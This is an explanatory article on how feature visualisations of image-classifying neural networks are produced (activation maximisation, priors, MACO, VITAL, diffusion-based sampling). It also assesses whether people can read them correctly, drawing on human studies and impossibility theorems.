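# Can people correctly interpret feature visualisations of neural networks?

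## What a feature visualisation is and what reading one correctly means

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image generated to make one chosen part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible. People use the image to infer what that part of the network detects. The technique comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, and researchers have used it mostly on networks that process photographs. Some of these networks are now used in settings where a mistaken account of them could do harm. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) mentions clinical decision support and autonomous driving. The images are often striking, and viewers usually see something in them straight away, but it may not be what the network detects. Part of the difficulty is defining what counts as a correct interpretation.

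### Units, activations and directions

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "traffic light" or "mud turtle". It computes these scores through a stack of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by its own weights and adds up the results. In many classifiers, the neuron's output, called its activation, is this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier scores a large set of labelled photographs correctly, but nobody assigns a role to any neuron. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons that respond to curved lines, therefore calls it surprising that any neurons have an apparent meaning.

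Many of the layers are convolutional, which means that they apply each filter, a small set of weights, at every position in the image. The activations of one filter across all positions make up a channel. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a LessWrong post about a small project from around October 2021, uses a convolutional neural network (CNN) called VGG19, which classifies images. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, one of VGG19's layers produces 512 channels, each a grid of 32 × 32 activations, so that layer alone has more than half a million neurons. Looking at a picture for each neuron would take too long, as Molnar points out in *Feature Visualization*, so researchers mostly visualise whole channels. This loses little information, because every neuron in a channel applies the same weights and so responds to the same pattern in a different place.

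A "unit" is whatever part of the network someone is trying to interpret. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts anything that turns the input into a single number as a unit. This includes neurons, channels and weighted combinations of neurons. Researchers call these combinations directions because a layer's response to an image can be described geometrically. If the layer has a thousand neurons, its response is a list of a thousand numbers, or a point in a space with a thousand axes. Each neuron is one axis, and a weighted combination points somewhere between the axes. In *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, and the visualisation of the sum was a black-and-white mosaic. Randomly chosen directions often looked interpretable too, though less often than single neurons did.

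A feature, finally, is the property of the input to which a unit or a direction responds.

### How the image comes about

During training the photographs stay as they are and the weights change. Activation maximisation, the procedure behind feature visualisations, does the opposite: it freezes the weights and changes the image. The code in the LessWrong post is short enough to follow step by step. It begins with 300 × 300 pixels of random noise and runs them through VGG19 as far as the chosen layer. There it averages the chosen channel over all positions, which gives one number. It then works out, for every pixel value, how much that number would rise or fall if the value went up slightly. This list of sensitivities is the gradient. The code shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the number, clips values that have left the permitted range, and starts again with the altered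 image. At each step, as Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* describes it, a pixel might become a little brighter or a little greener. With x for the image, a(x) for the activation and η for the size of the step, the rule is

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same rule but cautions that the search finds a local maximum. No small change to that image would increase the unit's activation, but a quite different image might. The LessWrong author took ten steps, which ran in about a minute on a laptop. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps for the images in their article. They also constrained the image, because the rule alone tends to produce unreadable noise.

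An alternative to optimising an image is to search a large collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most. These photographs, called dataset examples, show variety, and the search can include images that activate the unit only moderately. But a photograph may also contain things that have no effect on the unit. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs' faces, the unit may respond to eyes, snouts or fur, and the photographs cannot show which, because the three nearly always appear together. In an optimised image, everything is there because it raised the activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say in *Zoom In* that this establishes a causal link between what the image shows and the unit's response. They also use dataset examples to check how the unit behaves on real images and whether a second sort of thing activates it. Their causal argument is strongest when the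 image is optimised only to raise the activation. When other constraints also shape the image, some of its content may come from them.

### Inception V1

Much of what researchers believe about feature visualisations comes from a single network, Google's Inception V1, which also goes by the name GoogLeNet. Its training data was ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, was an effort to take this one apart. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published a visualisation of every channel in it. The captions of their opening figure, which Koop (2021), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces in his lecture slides, describe a progression through the layers:

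| Layer | What the visualisations appear to show |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | edges |
| mixed3a | textures |
| mixed4a | patterns |
| mixed4b, mixed4c | parts |
| mixed4d, mixed4e | objects |

Layer mixed3b contains a family of curve detectors, each of which responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation. A more complex unit responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Its visualisation has a geometry that no dog could have, but Olah and colleagues still found it very informative about what activates the unit.

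The progression is only rough. A later survey of the network's first five layers by Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI, quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, lists eye detectors and even crude detectors for very small heads. These are in layers well below the ones that the captions label "parts". People also chose the names "texture", "part" and "object" after looking at the pictures, so the progression is a finding about the network only if those people read the pictures correctly.

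Researchers have since moved on to other architectures. Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers. They tested directions recovered with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to represent activations using only a few directions out of many. Each participant still saw a feature visualisation, alongside nine photographs that strongly activated the same direction and heatmaps showing where it was active in them.

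### How much of the work the viewer does

The LessWrong post describes checking the results by eye. The author thought the output of the first run looked like features, then visualised one channel of VGG19 and compared the picture with the one in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of visualisations. The two pictures were not identical, but the author judged them "clearly the same feature".

A commenter suggested that image interpretability seems easy mostly because "humans are already really good at interpreting 2D images with local structure". The author thought this was a good point and wondered how much of the success came from people "doing the hard work". The author was also unsure whether anyone will be able to interpret more advanced networks, especially if these evolve features that do not overlap with the way humans process inputs.

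The commenter's remark explains why reading the images feels easy, but gives no reason to think the readings are right. Someone with a lifetime's practice at finding eyes, fur and wheels will find them quickly in an ambiguous picture, whether or not they are what raised the activation. This habit is a great help when the network's features resemble human ones, but it can turn a strange pattern into a familiar one when they don't, and the viewer may not notice the difference.

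The field's vocabulary may hide the problem further. A user of the same forum complained, in *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, that researchers implicitly define features in a human-centred way, as though networks ought to divide up images as people do. The complaint has some basis in *Zoom In*, whose glossary defines a "meaningful feature" as one that responds to an "articulable property of the input". Under that definition, a feature that responds reliably to a property no one can put into words would not be meaningful.

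Olah and colleagues report that after thousands of hours of studying neurons, they came to believe that the typical neuron is understandable, and that many that at first seemed mysterious turned out to have a simple explanation. But they used much more than visualisations to reach this view. For the curve detectors, visualisation was one of seven lines of evidence. Their experience is therefore evidence about whether patient specialists can understand a neuron, but much weaker evidence about whether someone who looks only at the image will read it correctly.

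### What counts as a correct reading

Suppose that a viewer looks at a visualisation and says "the top of a dog's head". No answer key exists to mark this against, since training leaves behind no list of what each unit is for. What anyone can obtain is the unit's activation on any image whatever, and a reading ought to help a person anticipate those activations. It is correct to the extent that the person who holds it can do four things:

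1. predict which new images will activate the unit
2. point to the place in a new image where the feature occurs
3. describe the feature in words that fit the images and that other people would recognise
4. predict how the activation will change when someone alters the image.

Experimenters have usually tested the first ability by showing people two new images and asking which one activates the unit. Colin and colleagues measure the second, which they call localizability, by having people click on a new image, and the third, which they call semanticity, by having people write a short description. Olah and colleagues tested something like the fourth on the curve detectors. When they rotated photographs that activated one detector, its activation gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation activated instead, as one would expect from the reading "a curve at this angle".

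Unit 143 in layer mixed4a of Inception V1 shows why one ability is not enough. Its plain visualisation contains two eyes and edges that curve downwards, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that a viewer might think the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several visualisations at once, optimising them to differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upwards. So they revised their reading to something closer to fur texture, which the dataset examples broadly supported. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon whose texture and colour were similar to those of dog fur.

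Both readings would do well on ordinary portraits of dogs, because heads and fur appear together in them. A photograph of a dog's flank would distinguish the two readings, as would a portrait with the eyes painted out but the fur intact. The fourth ability is included because a person can predict a unit's response to natural photographs very well while holding a false belief about which property causes it. The error shows only when someone varies one property without the other.

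A person can also have some of these abilities without the others. Colin and colleagues observe that a feature may be active in a predictable place but hard to describe, or easy to name but hard to point to. Someone who could pick the right images, click on the right spots and predict the effect of every change, but had no word for the texture, would understand everything about the unit that matters to the network's behaviour. Someone who could only name the feature would understand less. "Something doggy", for example, fits the images of unit 143 under either reading, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The list leaves out confidence because, of the six models that Colin and colleagues compared, the one whose features people described most confidently came last when people had to point to them.

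### From the unit to a claim about the network

In feature visualisation, optimisation turns a unit's behaviour into an image. A viewer sees something in the image and, on that basis, makes a claim about what the network computes. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are sound.

A viewer could describe the picture perfectly and still be wrong about what the unit responds to, because the picture itself may misrepresent the unit. The search may have found only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit, as it did with unit 143, or the constraints may have added something of their own. The strongest kind of constraint, a model learned from real photographs, gives the most lifelike results, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it can be unclear what came from the network and what came from the learned model.

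In other cases the picture is faithful but the viewer misperceives it. Eyes draw more attention than texture does, so a person may report the eyes and miss the texture that accounts for most of the activation. The LessWrong exchange raises this possibility.

A viewer can also see accurately what is in a faithful picture and still claim too much. "There is a cat's face in this image" describes one image, but "this unit detects cats' faces" is a claim about every image the network might receive. That claim is false of some units whose visualisations show a cat, such as unit 55 in layer mixed4e, which also responds to the fronts of cars. "The network uses this unit to recognise cats" goes further still, because it is about what later layers do with the unit's activation, which a picture of what excites the unit doesn't show.

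A true claim about a unit does not prove that the inference from its visualisation worked. ImageNet classifiers must distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and Inception V1 has many neurons that respond to dog-related features. Someone who has seen no visualisation could therefore reasonably guess that many of its later units have "something to do with dogs". To find out whether visualisations help, an experimenter has to compare people who saw them with people who saw only dataset examples, or nothing.

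## How the images are made readable

Activation maximisation by itself usually ends in noise. The images that people interpret come from an altered version of it, in which the search gives up some activation for a picture that looks more natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the problem as

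x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activation on the image x and R(x) is a number that grows as the image looks less natural. The constant λ sets how much naturalness counts. Researchers call R a regulariser or a prior. The search still starts from random noise and climbs the gradient, but each step now has two terms:

x ← x + η · [∂a(x)/∂x − λ · ∂R(x)/∂x]

An image of two pixels, with brightness 0.6 and 0.4, shows what the second term does. Suppose the unit's activation a is three times the first brightness minus the second, which gives 1.4. The gradient of a is then (3, −1), so brightening the first pixel raises the activation and brightening the second lowers it. If R is the squared difference between the two pixels, which penalises abrupt changes, its gradient is (0.4, −0.4). With η = 0.1 and λ = 2, the bracket is (3 − 0.8, −1 + 0.8) = (2.2, −0.2), and the pixels move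 to 0.82 and 0.38. The table shows the result of the same step for three values of λ.

| λ | Pixels after the step | Activation | Difference between the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.30 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.82 and 0.38 | 2.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.70 and 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.20 |

A larger λ gives a smoother image but a smaller gain in activation. In the last row, the penalty has also brightened the second pixel from 0.4 to 0.5, even though brightness there lowers the activation. A real image has about 150,000 pixel values, and nothing in the image shows which of them are due to R.

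The choice of a(x) also affects the images. A classifier produces a raw score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The easiest way to raise one category's probability is often to make the others unlikely, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images by maximising the raw score instead. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, see an advantage in maximising the probability. An image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, so it may not show what is particular to the hartebeest unit.

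### Why the search finds noise

With λ at zero, the search is plain gradient ascent. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that using this method to maximise a category's probability quickly produced images that nobody could recognise but that the network classified with over 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues' image for "bell pepper" is a field of fine, brightly coloured speckle.

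The search can return unreadable images partly because it can change every pixel independently of its neighbours, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike. Almost all the images it can produce therefore don't look like anything recognisable, and some of them activate the unit strongly.

The architecture of the network also biases the search towards fine patterns. A strided convolution moves its filter more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. When the gradient is passed back from the unit to the image, each pixel receives a contribution from every filter position that covered it, so every second pixel tends to change more. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect because it passes the whole gradient to the position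 that held that value. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The search adds a little of that pattern to the image at every step.

They consider this an important part of the cause but say they do not fully understand the noise. Carefully tuning the step size didn't remove it. When they ran the search for long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs tended to appear, but the fine patterns still dominated the image.

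A third factor is the network's own sensitivity to fine detail. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* connects the noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them. Both depend on the network responding strongly to detail that people barely notice. Fel and colleagues add that the patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which suggests that the architecture is not the only cause. Some of the "noise" may therefore be detail that the network uses on real photographs, in which case removing it hides part of what the network responds to.

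### Constraints, from weak to strong

The simplest remedy is to penalise fine detail directly. R can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, much as in the two-pixel example. Alternatively, the code can blur the image slightly at every step, which needs no explicit R. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes a method that shrinks all pixel values by a small factor at each step, which limits extreme colours, and then applies a very light blur. The images became more recognisable. But blurring weakens edges as well as noise. A unit that responds to sharp outlines may get a visualisation full of soft blobs, and a viewer could mistake the softness for a property of the unit. A bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour and leaves strong edges alone, reduces the problem somewhat.

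Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step of the search, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A speckle that works because it lines up exactly with the network's grid of filters stops working once it moves by a pixel. For most of the images in their article, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Even small movements were very effective. This method imposes less on the image than blurring does, but rotation and scaling smear any pattern that is only a pixel or two wide, whether or not the unit responds to it. The resulting image may also make the unit look more tolerant of such changes than it is.

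Their main contribution was to change the coordinates used in the search. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, called the Fourier basis, which range from broad waves that span the whole picture to ripples a few pixels wide. In photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy. The code adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, and it scales them so that all frequencies have equal energy. A step of a given size then changes the broad waves much more than the ripples. The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the code measures this correlation in the training set and switches to colour coordinates that remove it.

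The new coordinates change the route of the search, and therefore which of the many local maxima it reaches. They aren't strictly a penalty, because the best possible image remains the same and ripples can still form if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not determine whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a regulariser. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving when they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that the coordinates only add speed, but the coordinates also seemed to reduce the fine patterns even with every other constraint switched off, which suggests that they regularise too. Either way, the search now begins with broad shapes and with colour combinations that are common in photographs. If a visualisation's colours look natural, that is partly because they reflect the statistics of the training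 set.

All these constraints act locally, so the image as a whole can remain incoherent. A visualisation of "bell pepper" may contain pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune countered this by concentrating the changes near the centre and by starting from an average of real training photographs instead of noise. The results had better overall structure. But the scattered pieces may accurately show what the network learned. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network ever learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local clues such as shiny green skin. They also note that the scattering could come from the search itself, since adding another patch of skin is an easy way to raise the activation. Once the procedure favours one object in the middle of the frame, its images no longer help to decide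 between these explanations.

The strongest constraint is a learned image generator, a second network that turns a short code into a realistic picture. Nguyen and several co-authors introduced this version in 2016. They trained a generator G to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from codes of 4,096 numbers, and then searched for the best code h instead of the best pixels:

h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

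Every change to the code alters the whole picture in a coordinated way, and the search can reach only images that the generator can draw. High-frequency noise mostly disappears, and the colours and overall structure look far more natural than with earlier methods. However, the images varied little and looked much like the nine photographs that activated the unit most, which makes it less clear what the optimisation added beyond a search of the dataset.

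A project by Gabriel Goh, which Offert (2017) discusses in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, shows how hard it is to tell whether the content of an image comes from the network or the generator. Goh used this method on a Yahoo network that detects pornography. The images that the network rated least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that the training set had probably contained such landscapes as examples of harmless pictures, and Offert treats the result as a case of human bias in the network. That may well be right, but a generator trained on photographs can produce only the kinds of image it has learned to produce, so the scenery may owe something to the generator. Yahoo had not released the training data, so nobody outside the company could check.

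### What a constraint costs

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert order these methods by how strongly they constrain the image. The weakest is optimisation without constraints, which yields adversarial noise. Frequency penalties, random transformations and learned generators come next, in that order, and the strongest is a plain search for dataset examples. Weakly constrained methods avoid misleading correlations but show little about how the network behaves on real images. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but make it less clear whether their content comes from the network.

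The formula itself shows why no setting escapes this. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the image with the highest a(x) − λR(x) is also the one with the highest value of

exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor works like a probability that the researcher assigned to every image before the search began, independently of the unit. It is high for smooth images if R is the total variation, and for centred objects if R favours the centre. Every visualisation therefore combines what the unit responds to with what the researcher assumed images look like. Offert calls such a constraint a "pre-interpretation" because the researcher has already translated the unit's response into natural-looking terms before a viewer tries to understand it.

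Fel and colleagues measured how much the random transformations reduce activation in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. When they visualised its output categories with the Fourier coordinates and random transformations, the average category score was 3.2. Without the transformations, the score rose to 12.4, but the images did worse on two measures of how closely they resembled photographs. A readable image may therefore produce a much weaker response than the strongest one the search can find.

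### Methods for larger networks

The 2017 method worked well on Inception V1 and VGG but much less well on deeper networks. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories in a vision transformer, then averaged the strength of the waves in them. The fine waves were much stronger than in photographs, which the researchers had not seen in older networks. They suggest that the method's extra weight on broad waves is not enough for very deep networks.

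Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), needs no λ. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. They chose to optimise phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO also replaces the long list of transformations with two, random cropping and added noise. But the fixed magnitudes are also an insertion. If a unit responds to an unusually dense pattern of fine stripes, MACO cannot make the stripes stronger than the average across the photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualisation may sometimes need magnitudes that differ from those of natural images.

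Researchers tested MACO on people as well as with image metrics. Each of 174 online participants saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and had to pick the copy that the network would favour. Some saw MACO images as a guide, some saw images made with the 2017 recipe, and some saw no visualisation. MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 to 2.5 compared with no images, depending on whether a mask faded out their less important areas. The older images made no significant difference. The results are encouraging for MACO, but every unit in the test was an output category such as broccoli, hot dog or computer mouse. A participant who recognises broccoli in the visualisation knows at once which part of the photograph matters. The experiment did not include hidden units, which have no such names.

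*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches a synthetic image to reference photographs instead of maximising the activation. The photographs are random members of a category or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most. The method adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the photographs. To compare the distributions, it sorts the values in each channel and matches them by rank, largest with largest and so on. If a channel has the values 0, 0, 1 and 5 on a photograph but 4, 5, 5 and 5 on the synthetic image, the synthetic image is repeating a pattern that the photograph contains once, and the matching will remove the repeats.

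Matching photographs brings back the weakness of dataset examples. If grass appears in most photographs of birds, the method will reproduce grass even for a unit that responds only to beaks. VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit. Görgün and colleagues show an example in which the picture for an ear unit contains ears without the background, which suggests that the weighting helps. But the picture then depends on how accurate the estimate is, and the causal argument that everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation no longer applies in its original form.

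The improvement is very large by image metrics. Görgün and colleagues gave the visualisations to CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, and counted how often it classified them correctly. The figures are percentages, and the "photographs" column gives CLIP's score on real ImageNet images.

| Network visualised | Photographs | 2017 recipe | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
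| ResNet50 | 69 | 7 | 13 | 67 |
| ConvNeXt | 66 | 3 | 7 | 64 |
| DenseNet121 | 71 | 5 | 9 | 59 |
| ViT-L-16 | 65 | 2 | 4 | 68 |
| ViT-L-32 | 66 | 10 | 18 | 56 |

For one of the two transformers, CLIP recognised the synthetic images more often than real photographs. This is good evidence that VITAL makes recognisable pictures of a category, but weaker evidence about the network under study, because the reference photographs already showed that category.

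Such metrics also depend heavily on the set-up. When Fel and colleagues made MACO images from one version of ResNet50, six other classifiers classified between 82% and 97% of them correctly. When Görgün and colleagues made MACO images from a ResNet50 at a lower resolution, the network itself classified only 29% correctly. The different network versions and resolutions may explain the gap, but it is wide enough to make small advantages on these metrics hard to trust.

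VITAL's human study had 58 participants and three tasks. Participants rated how well an image fitted a given category name, rated how well an image for a hidden unit matched the patches that activate the unit most, and described an image in their own words without any hint. VITAL came first in all three. The second task is close to what VITAL optimises, since it builds its images to match such patches, so the free descriptions are more informative. According to a text-comparison model, descriptions of VITAL's images were much closer to the true category name than descriptions of the other methods' images, with a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher. But this task again used output categories, which have a correct name to compare with. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice study modelled on earlier work, and VITAL did best there too.

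Other recent work has applied the older method to new networks without testing the resulting images on people. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi use the Fourier coordinates and random transformations on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They also visualise hidden layers, treating each of the transformer's internal dimensions as a channel and combining its activations over all patches. They judge the results by eye. The images from all four networks show red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly", but the transformer's images are more diffuse and harder to read. They attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image, and suggest that larger models form more abstract representations.

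Diffuse images could come from poor optimisation rather than from abstract features. Zhu and Cangelosi themselves say that optimisation gets harder as models grow, because the gradients tend to be less informative. Görgün and colleagues got sharp images from two larger transformers, but they used a much stronger prior, so their result doesn't settle which explanation is right either.

The most recent of these methods treats the search for a single best image as the mistake. Zhou and colleagues argue that the image with the highest score can be extreme and quite unlike anything typical. They ask instead how the unit would shift the whole range of natural images. Write p(x) for the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) for the activation. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one that differs least from p. Their measure of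 difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where a larger β corresponds to a higher required activation. As an illustration, imagine a world with only three images, which have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and activations of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the new probabilities are about 67%, 18% and 15%. The rare image with a high activation has become fifteen times as likely, but the others remain in view. Activation maximisation would return the third image every time.

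Nobody has a formula for p, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture through many small corrections. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, adjusts each correction to raise the activation. They applied it to features that a kind of sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a recent image network. For 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, they tuned EnergyDPS, MACO and an earlier diffusion method to comparable activation levels. EnergyDPS scored higher than MACO on two automatic measures of image quality. Four human raters also scored how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, giving EnergyDPS an average of 2.9 out of 4 and MACO 1.9. The raters' written descriptions varied less from person to person for EnergyDPS. Two AI models used as raters ranked the methods in the same order as the human raters did.

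Zhou and colleagues call this a pilot study. It measures how clear the images seem, not whether a description predicts the feature's activation on other images. Diffusion models draw things that people can name, so raters would be expected to see clear concepts and agree on them even if the diffusion model supplied some of the content. In one experiment, the researchers guided the sampler with both a feature's activation and CLIP's score for a fixed text prompt. Across four images, the activation stayed between 16 and 18 while the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41, and the content changed markedly. Very different pictures can therefore produce about the same activation, and whatever else guides the search determines which picture appears. In EnergyDPS without the text prompt, that other guide is the diffusion model. The researchers accept that a prior based on natural images may favour naturalistic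 pictures and miss evidence that looks unnatural but is relevant to the network being studied.

### Selection for intelligibility

Each method so far has a constraint that can be written down and examined. Researchers also influence the images in a way that no formula includes, by adjusting the procedure itself until they like the results. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* describes two levels of "iterative tweaking". The algorithm adjusts pixels to raise the activation, and the researchers adjust the algorithm to make the images more intelligible, keeping only the changes that help. The article compares this with a psychologist who tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. Feature visualisation has no custom of pre-registration, in which researchers commit to a procedure before seeing its results.

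Researchers openly select for images that people can read. Nguyen and colleagues say they want to restrict the search to "a distribution of images that we can interpret". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred raw scores to probabilities because the images had better visual quality, and they state in a caption that they hand-picked the random directions on display for interpretability. Newer image metrics make this selection more systematic but don't remove it, because they give higher scores to images that resemble photographs.

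Selection matters because an observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untuned procedure gives a readable image for 60% of units with human-like features and 10% of units without them. A readable image then multiplies the odds that the feature is human-like by six. If researchers tune the procedure until the rates are 95% and 60%, the images look much better, but each readable one multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. Nobody knows the real rates, but tuning has pushed them in this direction, because researchers judged the procedure by how readable its images were and had no independent way to identify the units that ought to look strange. The article concludes that images made this way cannot test whether networks learn features that people can understand.

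The argument is weaker against comparisons. Tuning that makes everything more readable would not alone explain why single neurons looked interpretable more often than random directions, although it might if the researchers had tuned mainly on neurons. The argument also mostly doesn't apply to experiments like the one on MACO, because if people who see the images predict the network's behaviour better than people who don't, the images carry information, however their makers chose the settings.

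The Explainable Intelligent Systems article itself acknowledges that a picture that proves nothing can still suggest something worth testing. Exploratory work has to come first when nobody yet knows which hypotheses to formulate, and a tuned visualisation may well show the most intelligible part of what a unit does. The fur interpretation of unit 143, for example, began with a set of deliberately varied visualisations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that pushing visualisations to differ can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear, but the photographs that later supported the fur interpretation did not depend on the optimisation.

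## What a strongest response can and cannot tell about a unit

Even if someone solved every problem with priors and could compute the image that most activates any given unit, that image would show only how the unit responds to a single input. An interpretation of the unit has to hold for every image, or at least for every photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into theorems and then looked for signs of the problem in an ordinary network.

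### Two units with the same peak

To simplify the argument, let a single number x between 0 and 1 stand in for the image, such as the share of the picture that fur covers. Imagine two units whose activation rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, along two straight lines that meet at a point in between. The late unit's activation reaches only 0.01 at x = 0.99, while the early unit's is already 0.99 at x = 0.01.

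| x | Late unit | Early unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a dog fills half the frame, the late unit hardly responds and the early unit is almost at its maximum. Yet activation maximisation gives both units the same picture, a frame full of fur, and a search for the weakest response also gives both the same picture, one with no fur. From these pictures, a viewer would call both units fur detectors.

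No rule that uses only the extremes can do well on both units at x = 0.5. The two units have identical extremes, so the rule must give the same guess g for both. Its error is the distance from g to 0.005 for the late unit and from g to 0.995 for the early one. These errors add up to at least 0.99, so at least one of them is 0.495 or more. Guessing 0.5 makes both errors 0.495, and any other guess makes one of them larger. The result is nearly the same everywhere between x = 0.01 and x = 0.99, because the two units differ by about 0.99 throughout that range.

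A strong response to a single image refutes any reading on which the unit should not respond to that image. For example, one of the varied visualisations of unit 143 contained no eyes, which ruled out the idea that the unit needs eyes. But one strong response cannot confirm a reading, because many different units could respond strongly to the same image.

### What the theorems rule out

In the theory of Geirhos and colleagues, an image is a list of d values between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function f that gives each image an activation between 0 and 1. Four items represent the feature visualisation:

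Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A viewer given the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with both activation values, would have more information than real viewers get. In practice, the search finds a local maximum that a prior has helped to shape, and many viewers never see a minimising image.

A decoder is any rule that turns the four items into a predicted activation for every image. It represents the viewer, and the theorems hold however it works, whether it is a formula or a person with years of practice. A decoder's score is its largest error on any image.

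A decoder that ignores both pictures and always predicts the value halfway between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2, because no activation lies outside the range (Proposition 1). No decoder can guarantee a smaller error (Theorem 1). For any decoder and any unit, there is a unit with the same four items on which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range for some image.

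The proof uses two functions much like the late and early units. One stays at the minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max, then rises in a straight line. The other rises in a straight line to the maximum by the halfway point, then stays there. A large enough neural network can reproduce any such function exactly, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help tell the two apart. Knowing that training produced the unit doesn't help either, because each function is the best fit for some set of data.

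Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the decoder only has to tell whether the activation for a new image is nearer to the maximum or to the minimum. The decoder still cannot be right about both functions in the same pair, because at the halfway point one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. For any unit whose activation varies, there is again a unit with the same extremes for which the decoder gets some image wrong.

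Geirhos and colleagues then asked how much a viewer would need to know in advance for the extremes to be enough. Their table of results includes affine, monotonic and convex functions. An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A monotonic function never switches between rising and falling as the inputs increase. A convex function never rises above the line segment between any two points on its graph.

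| Known about the unit in advance | Can the viewer predict its activation, exactly or approximately? | Can the viewer tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Part of a neural network | No | No |
| Part of a network that fits some data best | No | No |
| Changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only for small L |
| Consists of affine pieces | No | No |
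| Monotonic | No | No |
| Convex | No | No |
| Affine, several inputs | No | No |
| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes |

Geirhos and colleagues prove a weaker negative result for convex functions, for which the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

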